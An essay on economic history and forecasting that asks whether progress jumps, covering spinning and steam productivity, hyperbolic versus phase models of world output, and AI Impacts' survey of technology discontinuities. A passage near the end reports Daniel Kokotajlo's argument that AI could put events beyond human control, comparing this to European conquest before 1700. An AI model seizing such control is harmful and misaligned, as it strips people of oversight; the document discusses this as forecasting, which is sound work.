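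Most of the improvement in output per worker came after the inventions. Workers on the first mules produced 40 hanks a day, five times the hand rate, or a little over two doublings. Later improvements raised this to 141 hanks in the 1790s and 828 by the early 1830s. That was a twentyfold rise from the first mules, or more than four further doublings, with growth of between 5 and 6 per cent a year for half a century. Between the 1790s and the 1830s, the average mule gained 76 per cent more spindles, each worker came to tend 39 per cent more mules, and each spindle produced 140 per cent more yarn, mainly because the machines ran faster. Maw and colleagues traced the growth in machine size through 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machinery. The average mule had about 100 spindles in the late 1780s, about 200 in the late 1790s and over 300 by the early 1830s.

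Whether the first step was a jump depends on how fast hand spinning had been improving, for which there is no data series. The jenny's threefold gain would amount to nearly 600 years of progress if hand spinning had been improving at 0.2 per cent a year, or about 115 years at 1 per cent. But Hargreaves's prototype had only eight spindles. At the same output per spindle, it would have outproduced the wheel by about 60 per cent, so the threefold gain may have come in two or more steps.

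Output per worker across the whole industry shows little sign of a jump. If the workers who prepared the cotton are counted along with those who spun it, a full-time worker produced about 94 pounds of yarn a year by hand, 223 in the late 1780s, 894 in 1817 and 2,919 in 1850. Output per worker therefore grew by between 3.5 and 5 per cent a year in every interval. These figures ignore the fineness of the yarn, so they leave out some of the mule's advantage, but they suggest that the growth rate changed sharply and lastingly in the 1760s or 1770s. A worker's output jumped with the move from a wheel to a jenny, but the industry's average rose only as fast as workers made that move.

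### Steam engines and the coal they burned

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled it with a spray of water. The steam condensed, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The engine used much of its fuel to reheat the cylinder for the next stroke. James Watt's improved engine, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel, which kept the cylinder hot. The usual measure of progress is the coal an engine burned to deliver one horsepower for one hour.

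| Engine | Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|
| Newcomen, from 1712 | 30 to 45 |
| Newcomen type, improved by John Smeaton, about 1770 | 17 to 18 |
| Watt, from 1776 | 7.5 at best; 12.5 in Crafts's figures |
| Cornish pumping engines, early 1840s average | about 3 |
| High-pressure engines generally, mid-nineteenth century | 5 |
| Very high-pressure engines, early twentieth century | 2 |

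Ayres gives the figures for the first two engines and Watt's best. The 12.5-pound figure and the last two rows come from Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*.

Watt's engine was a jump in fuel efficiency, though not an enormous one. Between Newcomen's better engines and Smeaton's, coal use fell by about 0.9 per cent a year, which puts Watt's best figure some 90 years ahead of the trend. If the early engines really burned 45 pounds, the earlier trend was steeper and the jump shrinks to about 50 years. With Crafts's figure of 12.5 pounds for Watt's engine, the jump is between 20 and 40 years. These estimates all rest on a trend drawn through two points. The gain also did not come all at once. Watt thought the separate condenser alone would only halve the fuel used by a Newcomen engine. The rest of the gain needed accurately bored cylinders, which John Wilkinson's new boring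 machine supplied, and the design did not settle until about 1785.

The Cornish engines improved much more smoothly. Coal was expensive in Cornwall, and engineers at its mines developed high-pressure steam early in the nineteenth century. From 1811 a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, let them compare their engines' performance. Its averages correspond to roughly 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in 1813 and 3 in the early 1840s. Nuvolari (2004), in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, treats this as a case of collective invention, in which many engineers improved a shared design. Textile mills could not profitably adopt high-pressure steam until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s.

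### Steam's contribution to growth

Very few businesses used steam at first. It supplied 35,000 of Britain's 170,000 horsepower in 1800 and did not match water power until 1830, when each supplied 160,000. Crafts estimated how much steam added to the growth of output per worker, using a version of the sector-share rule. Between 1800 and 1830, the owners of steam engines earned about 0.4 per cent of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.02 percentage points a year. Crafts also included a term for steam power becoming cheaper to supply, but set it at zero for those years because the cost to a Manchester mill hardly changed.

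| Period | Steam engines, points a year | Railways, points a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Nick von Tunzelmann had earlier estimated that without Watt's engine, Britain's national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1 per cent lower, a figure Crafts (2002) cites in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*. At the growth rates of the time, the economy would have made up that loss in about three weeks.

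Ayres calls this kind of sum "fundamentally misleading" because it assumes that Watt's customers could have done the same work with older engines by spending more on coal. Unlike the older engines, Watt's could turn machinery directly, which made them suitable for flour mills, rolling mills and spinning factories, and the same line of development eventually led to the railway. The objection seems right for the nineteenth century as a whole. It is weaker for the years before 1830, when water was still the cheaper source of power in most of the textile industry, and the famous spinning machines had all been designed for other kinds of power. Ayres accepts that steam's economic impact was vastly greater after 1825. The table leaves out benefits that other industries got from steam without paying for them, but Crafts thinks including them would move even more of the total into the second half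 of the century.

### A few industries or the whole economy?

Crafts and Harley argue that a handful of industries changed radically during the Industrial Revolution, while most of the economy improved slowly or not at all. On their account, GDP grew smoothly mostly because those industries were a small part of the economy. This replaced a much broader view, held by the historian T. S. Ashton, that new methods appeared in farming, industry, transport and finance so suddenly that history offered hardly any comparable episode.

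Crafts estimates that cotton, woollens, iron, canals, shipping and railways together contributed 0.46 of the 0.78 percentage points by which output per worker grew each year between 1780 and 1860. Annual growth in output per worker had risen by about the same 0.46 points since the period before 1780, so on these figures a few industries could have caused the entire acceleration.

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson challenged the narrow view in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992). They argued that modern and traditional industries can't be clearly separated, because workshop trades that didn't use steam engines also changed their tools, products and division of labour. They also argued that national averages hide the transformation of particular regions, and that the usual figures omit much of the work of women and children, on whom the expanding industries relied heavily. Small workshops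 and services left few records, so estimates for them depend on assumptions. This last criticism also applies to the newer GDP series, particularly to its figures for housing and domestic service.

Productivity growth can also be checked without output figures, because if an economy gets more out of the same labour, land and capital, then wages, rents or profits have to rise relative to prices. Antràs and Voth (2000) used this method and estimated productivity growth of about 0.1 per cent a year between 1770 and 1800, and about 0.5 per cent between 1800 and 1830. These estimates leave very little room for widespread improvement in the eighteenth century, and rather more after 1800. But the method can't detect a better product sold at the old price, so it doesn't fully address Berg and Hudson's argument.

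Peter Temin looked for evidence in trade instead. Temin, in *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (1997), started from David Ricardo's theory that a country exports the goods its workers are relatively good at making. Suppose that one unit of good $i$ takes $a_i$ hours of work in Britain and $a_i^*$ hours abroad, and that wages are $w$ and $w^*$. Britain can undersell foreigners when

$$\frac{a_i^*}{a_i} > \frac{w}{w^*}.$$

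If British button-makers are 1.2 times as productive as foreign ones and British wages are 1.1 times as high, Britain can export buttons. If a cotton boom then raises wages across the country to 1.3 times the foreign level and button-making hasn't improved, British buttons become too expensive to export. *The Book of T*, a commentary on Temin's article, describes how exports can therefore be used to test two views of the period. Crafts and Harley's view implies that Britain would have exported little besides cotton and iron, while Ashton's implies that it would have exported a wide range of goods.

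Temin found that Britain exported a wide range of manufactures, and Harley and Crafts's own trade figures show this too. In 1841, cotton exports were 6.2 per cent of British national income and metal goods 1.5 per cent, but other textiles were another 2.8 per cent and miscellaneous manufactures 2.9 per cent. Exports of those miscellaneous goods had roughly doubled since 1770. Temin concluded that productivity must have risen in many industries.

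Harley and Crafts replied with a simulation of the British economy and its trading partners. Britain's population was growing fast on a fixed amount of land, so it needed more and more imported food. Cotton could not pay for all of it, because exporting more cotton pushed down the price, so Britain had to keep exporting its older products too. It could do so because buyers did not treat them as interchangeable with foreign versions. In the simulation, exports of miscellaneous manufactures grow 2.3-fold between 1770 and 1841, close to the real figure of 2.1, even though Harley and Crafts assume no technical progress in making them. When they remove the land shortage, the increase falls to 1.2-fold.

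The reply shows that Britain could have exported a wide range of goods even if technical change was narrow, so Temin's argument does not prove that the change was broad. The reply is weaker evidence that the change really was narrow, because its result depends on an assumption about how readily foreigners would have switched to rival goods, and its simulation fits other records badly. Exports of metal goods grow 31-fold in the simulation but grew only 4.5-fold in the records. It is still uncertain how much productivity growth came from the famous industries, but neither side's case requires a jump in the national total.

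### What GDP leaves out or records late

GDP measures new goods poorly. A price index compares the price of the same good at two dates, and there was no British price in 1770 for yarn that British spinners could not make. Statisticians can add such a good only after it appears, so they miss the largest fall in its cost, which happens when a good that was impossible to make becomes available, even at a high price.

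The choice of prices also matters for goods that already existed. Harley and Crafts assume that a given quantity of cotton goods took more than eleven times as much labour and capital to make in 1770 as in 1841. Valued at 1841 prices, the industry's output in 1770 was about 0.14 per cent of GDP, roughly a tenth of its share at 1770 prices. A GDP series that uses late prices therefore gives very little weight to cotton during its fastest growth, and one that uses early prices shows a sharper acceleration. Neither series is wrong, because cotton went from being a luxury to a cheap everyday good over the period.

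Measuring quality is a related problem, and computer prices give some idea of its size. Crafts cites figures showing that between 1979 and 1989, American statisticians, who adjust for computing power, recorded prices falling 7.3 percentage points a year faster than British statisticians did with traditional methods. No such adjustment exists for steam engines. His estimates count horsepower, so an engine that could turn a mill's machinery smoothly counts the same as one of equal power that could only pump water.

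Finally, a technology affects GDP when people use it widely, which can be long after its invention. By 1800 the best steam engines needed a quarter of the coal that Newcomen's had, but British GDP would have been almost the same without them. Crafts puts the delay at about 80 years for Watt's engine and about 40 for electricity in the United States, where the large gains came only after factories had been redesigned around electric motors. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), the published version of his steam study, dates the peak of steam's effect to about a century after Watt. Christiano's doubling test uses world output, so it would register such a technology when it came into wide use.

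## World output over ten thousand years

Christiano's doubling test concerns the world economy, of which Britain was a small part. Estimates of world output go back ten thousand years or more and cover both the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Researchers have fitted two kinds of curve to these estimates. One is a series of exponential phases, each much faster than the last, with the Industrial Revolution starting a new phase. The other is a single hyperbolic curve that includes the Industrial Revolution, with growth speeding up throughout as output rose.

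### Where the early figures come from

Before about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so the early figures for world output are mostly population estimates multiplied by a nearly constant income per head. In 1998 the economist Brad De Long published the first series covering a million years. He inferred income per head from how fast population was growing. His population figures back to 10,000 BC come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and the few earlier ones come from a 1960 article.

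*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) uses a series that starts in 10,000 BC, with world output of $1.6 billion a year at 1990 prices. Roodman explains in a plainer account for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, that this is 4 million people times $400, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for subsistence. The next data point comes 5,000 years later. Ancient China and Rome held censuses, but McEvedy and Jones had to guess the population for most other places and dates. They wrote that they did not often pull numbers "out of the sky."

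Christiano has set out the population figures that both sides of this debate use:

| Year | World population, millions | Growth since the previous date, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | – |
| 3000 BC | 14 | 0.02 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.06 |
| AD 1000 | 265 | 0.08 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.09 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.18 |
| 1820 | 1,000 | 0.41 |

The growth rate hardly changed between 3000 BC and 1500, and a modest error in the population estimates could reverse the order of the rates. If 350 million people were alive in AD 1000 instead of 265 million, growth was 0.10 per cent a year over the previous two thousand years and 0.04 per cent over the next five centuries. But no plausible error would remove the contrast between the earliest period and the years after 1500.

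### Hanson's sequence of growth phases

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, replaced De Long's oldest population figures with estimates based partly on genetic evidence, and began the series two million years ago with about ten thousand people. His simplest model adds several terms together, each growing at its own constant rate from the start:

$$Y(t) = \sum_i c_i\,e^{g_i t}.$$

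A fast-growing term that starts very small has no visible effect for a long time. Eventually it overtakes the slower terms, and the whole economy then grows at its rate.

Hanson needed four terms to fit the record well, and he could find no natural interpretation for the third, which doubles every 58 years. It seemed to be there only because the Industrial Revolution was more gradual than a plain sum of two exponentials allows. He therefore tried a second model with three phases, in which the old phase $x$ and the new phase $y$ combine as

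$$Y = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}.$$

Setting $a$ to 1 gives back the plain sum. A large $a$ makes the switch between phases sudden, and an $a$ near zero makes it very slow.

| Phase | Doubling time, four-term model | Largest term from | Doubling time, three-phase model | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
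| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the three-phase model, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the old and new rates. The weight on the new phase takes about $4.4/\big(a(g_y - g_x)\big)$ years to climb from 10 to 90 per cent. Hanson estimated $a$ at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry, which gives roughly 2,400 years for the first transition and 430 for the second. The farming transition therefore took about 1 per cent of a hunting-era doubling time, and the industrial one took nearly half of a farming-era doubling time. Hanson (2000), the last revision of the paper, also describes the Industrial Revolution as the smoother transition. Output doesn't jump in either transition, although its growth rate rises about a hundredfold.

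Hanson's models miss the data by an average of 1.7 or 1.8 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola he could fit, which reached infinity in 2004. His models should fit more closely, because each has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. He also ran a fairer test by fitting the models only to data up to 1900. The four-term model then predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, and output actually grew 37-fold. The three-phase model, which Hanson prefers, predicted 22-fold growth. Its formula also implies growth of about 5.5 per cent a year by 2020, but world output took 19 years to double after 2000, an average of about 3.7 per cent a year.

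If the next phase is faster than industry by the same factor as before, its doubling time in the three-phase model would be one to two and a half weeks. Hanson thought such a phase could well begin within a century. He sketched a path on which it arrives as gradually as industry did, as measured by $a$. That path would still fail Christiano's test, because by Hanson's formula output would rise by only about half over four years and then double within the next year. But a forecast based on two past transitions (or three, if one counts the growth of animal brains as an earlier phase, as Hanson does) can't be very reliable.

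### Kremer's and Roodman's hyperbolic models

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. They predicted, tongue in cheek, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

Michael Kremer gave this curve an economic explanation in 1993. More people have more ideas, and everybody can use an idea once somebody has had it, so technology improves faster in a larger population. Near subsistence, better technology soon raises the population rather than income per person, and the larger population then has ideas even faster. Kremer found support for this in societies long isolated from one another. Technology had advanced faster in those that began with more people.

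The model is the general equation for hyperbolic growth. With $y$ for population or output and $g$ for its growth rate, it reads

$$g = s\,y^{B},$$

where $s$ and $B$ are constants. Kremer estimated $B$ at 1.22 from population data reaching back a million years and ending in 1960. Roodman used world output since 10,000 BC and estimated 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. On his figure, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.46, so each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before.

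To find out when the curve reaches infinity, write the model as $dy/dt = s\,y^{1+B}$ and look at how $y^{-B}$ changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,y^{-B} = -B\,y^{-B-1}\,\frac{dy}{dt} = -Bs.$$

The right-hand side is constant, so $y^{-B}$ falls in a straight line from its starting value $y_0^{-B}$. It reaches zero, where $y$ is infinite, after

$$t = \frac{y_0^{-B}}{Bs} = \frac{1}{B\,s\,y_0^{B}} = \frac{1}{B\,g_0}$$

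years, with $g_0$ the growth rate at the start. An economy growing at 3.7 per cent a year with $B$ at 0.55 would have about 50 years left.

Roodman uses a small example to show why standard economics can produce such a curve. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. In the next generation, reinvestment is four times as large and adds 4 units to each input, bringing each to 6. Output rises ninefold to 36. If technology stays at its starting level, output goes from 1 to 2 to 4, which is ordinary exponential growth. The acceleration comes from reinvesting output in technology. The standard textbook model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, has no such acceleration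 because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the size of the economy.

Roodman also added chance, so that he could ask how likely the actual course of history was:

$$dY = (s\,Y^{1+B} + \delta Y)\,dt + \sigma\sqrt{Y \cdot Y^{1+B}}\;dW.$$

The first bracket contains accelerating growth and a steady rate of decay $\delta$. The last term adds a random shock, scaled by $\sigma$, at every moment. Shocks carry forward, so a plague or an early invention affects all later output. In twenty simulated histories starting from 10,000 BC, output reached infinity before 3000 BC in one and had still not done so by AD 5000 in others. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date for reaching infinity is 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the model must fail before that point, and as a hint that the world economy is less stable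 than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

### Was the Industrial Revolution on trend?

Measured by doubling times, the world economy sped up in stages. Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* lists the successive doublings of world output since the year 0, based on De Long's estimates:

| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
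| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The largest proportional drop in the doubling time of world output was from 600 years to 200, and that 200-year doubling ended before Watt sold his first engine. No doubling took less than a quarter as long as the one before it, so world output, like Britain's, passes the lengthened version of Christiano's test. Both fail if the limit is a factor of two instead of four.

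Passing this test doesn't show that the Industrial Revolution was on the hyperbolic trend. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) describes it as "almost perfectly on trend" on a chart of output against doubling time with two logarithmic axes, but calls the analysis very crude and takes no considered view. Because doubling times on such a chart range from thousands of years down to twenty, growth can be twice as fast as the trend and still appear close to the line. On charts that measure time backwards from a future date, the choice of date also affects how straight the line is. Counting back from 2100 instead of 2020 squeezes the last few decades together, which makes a recent slowdown harder to see.

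Roodman tested his random model by fitting it only to data up to 1700 and simulating many paths from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of them. He repeated the test for later dates, each time fitting the model to all the earlier data, and output was again above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913. If the model were right, the percentiles for the 14 dates he tested should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the chance of three in a row above 90 anywhere in the series would be only about 1 per cent. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth had broken with the past, even allowing for the acceleration already under way.

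This is fairly strong evidence against one smooth hyperbola with this kind of randomness, but it doesn't support a jump. The model's mathematical form also ties the size of the shocks to the rate of growth, and Roodman warns that this may misstate how erratic history was. With larger shocks, 1820 would look less unusual.

### The slowdown since about 1960

In Roodman's test, the results since 1990 are all low because the world economy has grown more slowly and steadily than the earlier record implies. In Christiano's list, acceleration stops with the 15-year doubling that ended in 1975. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the past half-century has been far below the long-run pattern.

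The formula $1/(Bg)$ implies that output would have had to be growing at about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019 to reach infinity in 2047, 28 years later. It was actually growing at little more than half that rate. Roodman's curve passes close to the actual level of output in 2019, but it rises much faster at that point than output did.

Population best explains why the acceleration ended. Its growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, which is why von Foerster's date in November 2026 now looks absurd. People began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the link between output and population growth in Kremer's model. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that theories in which growth depends on the number of people having ideas can therefore explain both the long acceleration and its end. On this account, hyperbolic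 growth would resume only with a substitute for human labour that an economy can produce more of as it grows. They think sufficiently capable AI could be one, and that there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

Roodman is less satisfied with the population explanation. American income per head has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, even though population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. If income growth depended closely on population growth, it should have slowed a good deal. He can't rule out that two centuries of steady growth in the leading economies are a temporary pause in a longer acceleration, or the start of a permanent slowdown.

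Recent work makes the slowdown look more lasting. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compared two models of productivity. In the usual model, productivity gains a constant percentage each year, and in theirs it gains a constant amount. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 per cent at first but by only 1 per cent fifty years later, when it has reached 200. They found strong evidence for constant amounts across countries and periods, and found that professional forecasts also fit that model better. In Roodman's equation, constant amounts correspond to a $B$ of −1. His estimate is for total output over twelve millennia, so the two results don't directly conflict. But anyone extrapolating from recent productivity alone would now have reason to expect growth to slow gradually rather than accelerate.

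### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether the record shows steady acceleration before the modern era. When he fitted the hyperbolic equation to world population up to 1700, he got a range for $B$ from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes both zero, which would mean plain exponential growth throughout the farming era, and 0.5, which is close to Roodman's value, so the test can't distinguish between them. Garfinkel thought the data were too poor for the result to matter much.

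Garfinkel relied more on what historians know about how each kind of society grew. Nomadic foragers couldn't accumulate much capital. Farmers could, and they grew by clearing land, spreading better crops and animals, and improving their methods through practice. Industrial economies added fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Some modern countries have stagnated for decades under bad institutions and then surged once that obstacle was gone, and population size explains little of this. He also collected radiocarbon studies, which use the number of dated remains from each period as a rough guide to population. They suggest separate surges in different regions as intensive farming took hold. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that such studies are useless for the question.

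Christiano replied that population grew about fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous ten thousand years, it would have multiplied by 13,000, which is far beyond any plausible error in the early data. He concluded that growth must have sped up during the farming era, well before industry. He conceded that the argument is sensitive to the estimate for the year 0. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same reasoning gives a hundredfold rise over the earlier ten thousand years, which is much easier to believe.

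He also objected that a model with three separate phases has more adjustable numbers, so it should have to fit much better to be preferred. Garfinkel had listed seven differences between farming and industrial economies, and he replied that there would need to be a reason for seven changes to happen together, because if they happened at different times, the overall change would be gradual. Garfinkel answered that one can believe the changes came within the same few centuries without knowing why, and that some of them probably caused others. Christiano found a sharp change more plausible for the start of farming, when people began to get more of their food from growing it than from foraging.

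The two also disagreed about the centuries after 1500. Christiano pointed out that growth clearly accelerated in the one period with tolerable data, and that three exponentials fit that period's growth badly. Garfinkel thought a messy transition between phases would look much the same, especially as new industries spread unevenly around the world. Potatoes and maize from the Americas may also have given Old World populations a boost that was unlikely to be repeated.

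Roodman's main complaint was that Garfinkel often tested whether $B$ equals 1, as in Kremer's theory, when any value above zero makes growth accelerate and output reach infinity at a finite date. He also wanted critics to specify how random errors behave in their preferred model, because otherwise nobody can tell which model fits better. But he accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, since his own test suggested it. He also doubted that elaborate mathematics could extract much from such poor data.

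Bouscasse and his co-authors estimate that English productivity began to grow only in 1600. That looks like a change of phase, which gives the phase view some support, though it came a century and a half before the factories. But the estimates don't rule out steady acceleration. With land fixed, and assuming it accounts for half of production, population growth of 0.09 per cent a year requires productivity to rise by only about half a per cent a decade, which is hard to tell from zero in medieval records.

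The two views differ more on when growth might accelerate than on whether it could. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that growth could speed up dramatically this century on either view, although the case is somewhat weaker if history consists of separate phases. Separate phases could also mean less warning. World output now doubles about every 19 years. If the next transition took the same fraction of the old economy's doubling time as the transition to farming did, it would last between two and three months. If it took the same fraction as the transition to industry, it would last about nine years.

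### European power and world output in 1700

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI development, objects to using world output to measure takeoff at all. On Roodman's chart, output in 1700 seems to be on the same trend as in antiquity. By then, however, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. Other societies could do little to reverse this, so power had shifted decisively before world growth changed in any obvious way. Kokotajlo expects that AI could likewise put events beyond human control before it shows up in output, since winning a political or military contest may take less time than rebuilding the world's industries (Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years).

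Christiano answered that the leading countries were already growing unusually fast. In Maddison's figures, the population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500, by 0.39 per cent between 1500 and 1700, and by 0.76 per cent between 1700 and 1820. Even at the first of these rates, world population would have risen about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, whereas the usual estimates imply something like 50-fold. Spain's population grew more slowly, by 0.11 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.13 per cent between 1500 and 1700.

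World output wasn't flat before 1700 either. In the series Kokotajlo used, it grew by about 0.10 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.27 per cent over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo replied that world growth had briefly been as fast in some earlier centuries, so people living before 1700 could reasonably have attributed the faster growth to recovery or chance. But he agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, and that this episode supported his argument less than he had thought. European conquest came before world output began to rise steeply, but by 1700 growth in Britain had been picking up for two centuries.

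## The AI Impacts survey of 38 technology trends

Jumps in single technologies, such as the one in cotton spinning, barely show up in national or world output. Between 2015 and 2020, Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo looked for such jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports their results for 38 trends, from the height of the tallest building to American deaths from syphilis. They wanted to know how often jumps occur and what predicts them, as a starting point for judging how likely AI is to make one.

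### How the team measured a jump

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, some came from questions on Facebook and Quora, and some from an image search for graphs with abrupt rises. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that AI Impacts also offered $50 to $500 for strong examples.

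The team had to choose metrics to turn each suggested technology into a trend. For Whitney's cotton gin, the metric could be the pounds of cotton a worker cleaned in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton, or the number of injuries. They mostly chose metrics for which they could find historical data, and often kept several for one technology. They left out metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the amount of seltzer a particular shop delivered to Grace's street each week, which would jump around the time her household discovered that the shop's seltzer was the cheapest. They did not finish investigating about fifty of the suggestions.

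AI Impacts then calculated a past rate of progress for each data point. A researcher looked at the record up to that date, decided when the current trend had begun, and treated that trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. The past rate was the average rate of progress between the trend's first and last points.

They then converted each new record into years. If the metric stood at $y_1$ in year $t_1$ and reaches $y_2$ in year $t_2$, and the past rate was $r$ units a year, the size of the jump in years is

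$$J = \frac{y_2 - y_1}{r} - (t_2 - t_1).$$

AI Impacts gives the example of a trend that had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now at 800. The 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so it is a 95-year jump. For an exponential trend growing at rate $g$, a rise from $y_1$ to $y_2$ would have taken $\ln(y_2/y_1)/g$ years at the old rate. Because this calculation subtracts the time that passed, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress all at once does not count as a jump.

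The team noted every jump of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. Finally, a researcher judged whether each jump was robust. A trend with few or erratic data points could plausibly continue in many ways, so a new point far above the best guess is not very surprising.

Measuring jumps in years makes them much easier to find in slow trends than in fast ones. If a metric has been growing by 0.1 per cent a year, a new record 11 per cent above the last one is a 100-year jump. At 1 per cent a year, a 100-year jump requires a record 2.7 times the last one. If the metric has been doubling every two years, it requires a record about a million billion times the last one, and even a ten-year jump requires a 32-fold improvement. One reader of the survey objected that this almost rules out recent technologies, and proposed measuring jumps against general technological progress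 instead of calendar time. The objection seems right. The absence of a large jump in a fast-moving field is weak evidence of smoothness, because hardly any improvement would be big enough to count as one.

The choice of metric can matter just as much. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the Eiffel Tower about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure then standing. The first trend was nearly flat, because in over four thousand years nobody had built anything more than a fifth taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid. The second trend fell whenever an old church spire was lost, and it rose by about two metres a year in the 1870s and 1880s. The Eiffel Tower is not among the survey's large robust jumps.

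### How many jumps the team found

| | All jumps of 10 years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of trends | 53 per cent | 39 per cent | 42 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The 88 jumps came from 63 events, since one event can set a record in several trends. Ten events produced the 14 large robust jumps:

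| Event | Year | Metric | Jump, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | about 9,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
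| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
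| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes each of these events and openly discusses the quality of the data, much of which came from Wikipedia. She expected further checking to change many details, but would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

Bridge spans show how much "robust" depends on judgment. The record for the longest span followed neither a straight line nor an exponential, so the team divided its history into five periods and fitted a straight line to each. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* reports eight jumps measured this way, four of them large. Only five of the eight were still jumps under every other straight line the team tried. Grace counted just the George Washington Bridge as a clear departure from the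 past. Its main span was 3,501 feet, and its deck was far thinner for its length than usual because the designer relied on a new, unconfirmed theory that long decks need less stiffening.

Germany built the Paris Gun in the First World War to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells rose to about 42 kilometres. The gun was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels quickly, but these flaws were acceptable because its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. If so, the jump in altitude came from a change in what people wanted, and the underlying technology may have improved gradually.

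### How often jumps happened

AI Impacts reports an average of 0.001 large robust jumps a year in each trend, or about one every thousand years. But these jumps made up 14 per cent of the total progress in an average trend, and 38 per cent in trends that had at least one.

The yearly rate depends on how the trends are averaged. AI Impacts also gives a rate of about 0.02 per cent a year, found by pooling the years of all the trends. If one trend covers 4,500 years, another covers 150, and each has one jump, the average of their separate rates is 0.34 per cent a year, but pooling them gives two jumps in 4,650 years, or 0.04 per cent a year. Trends that begin with thousands of years of poor data dominate the pooled figure, so the average of the separate rates, 0.1 per cent, is more useful for modern technologies, though it also includes some very long records.

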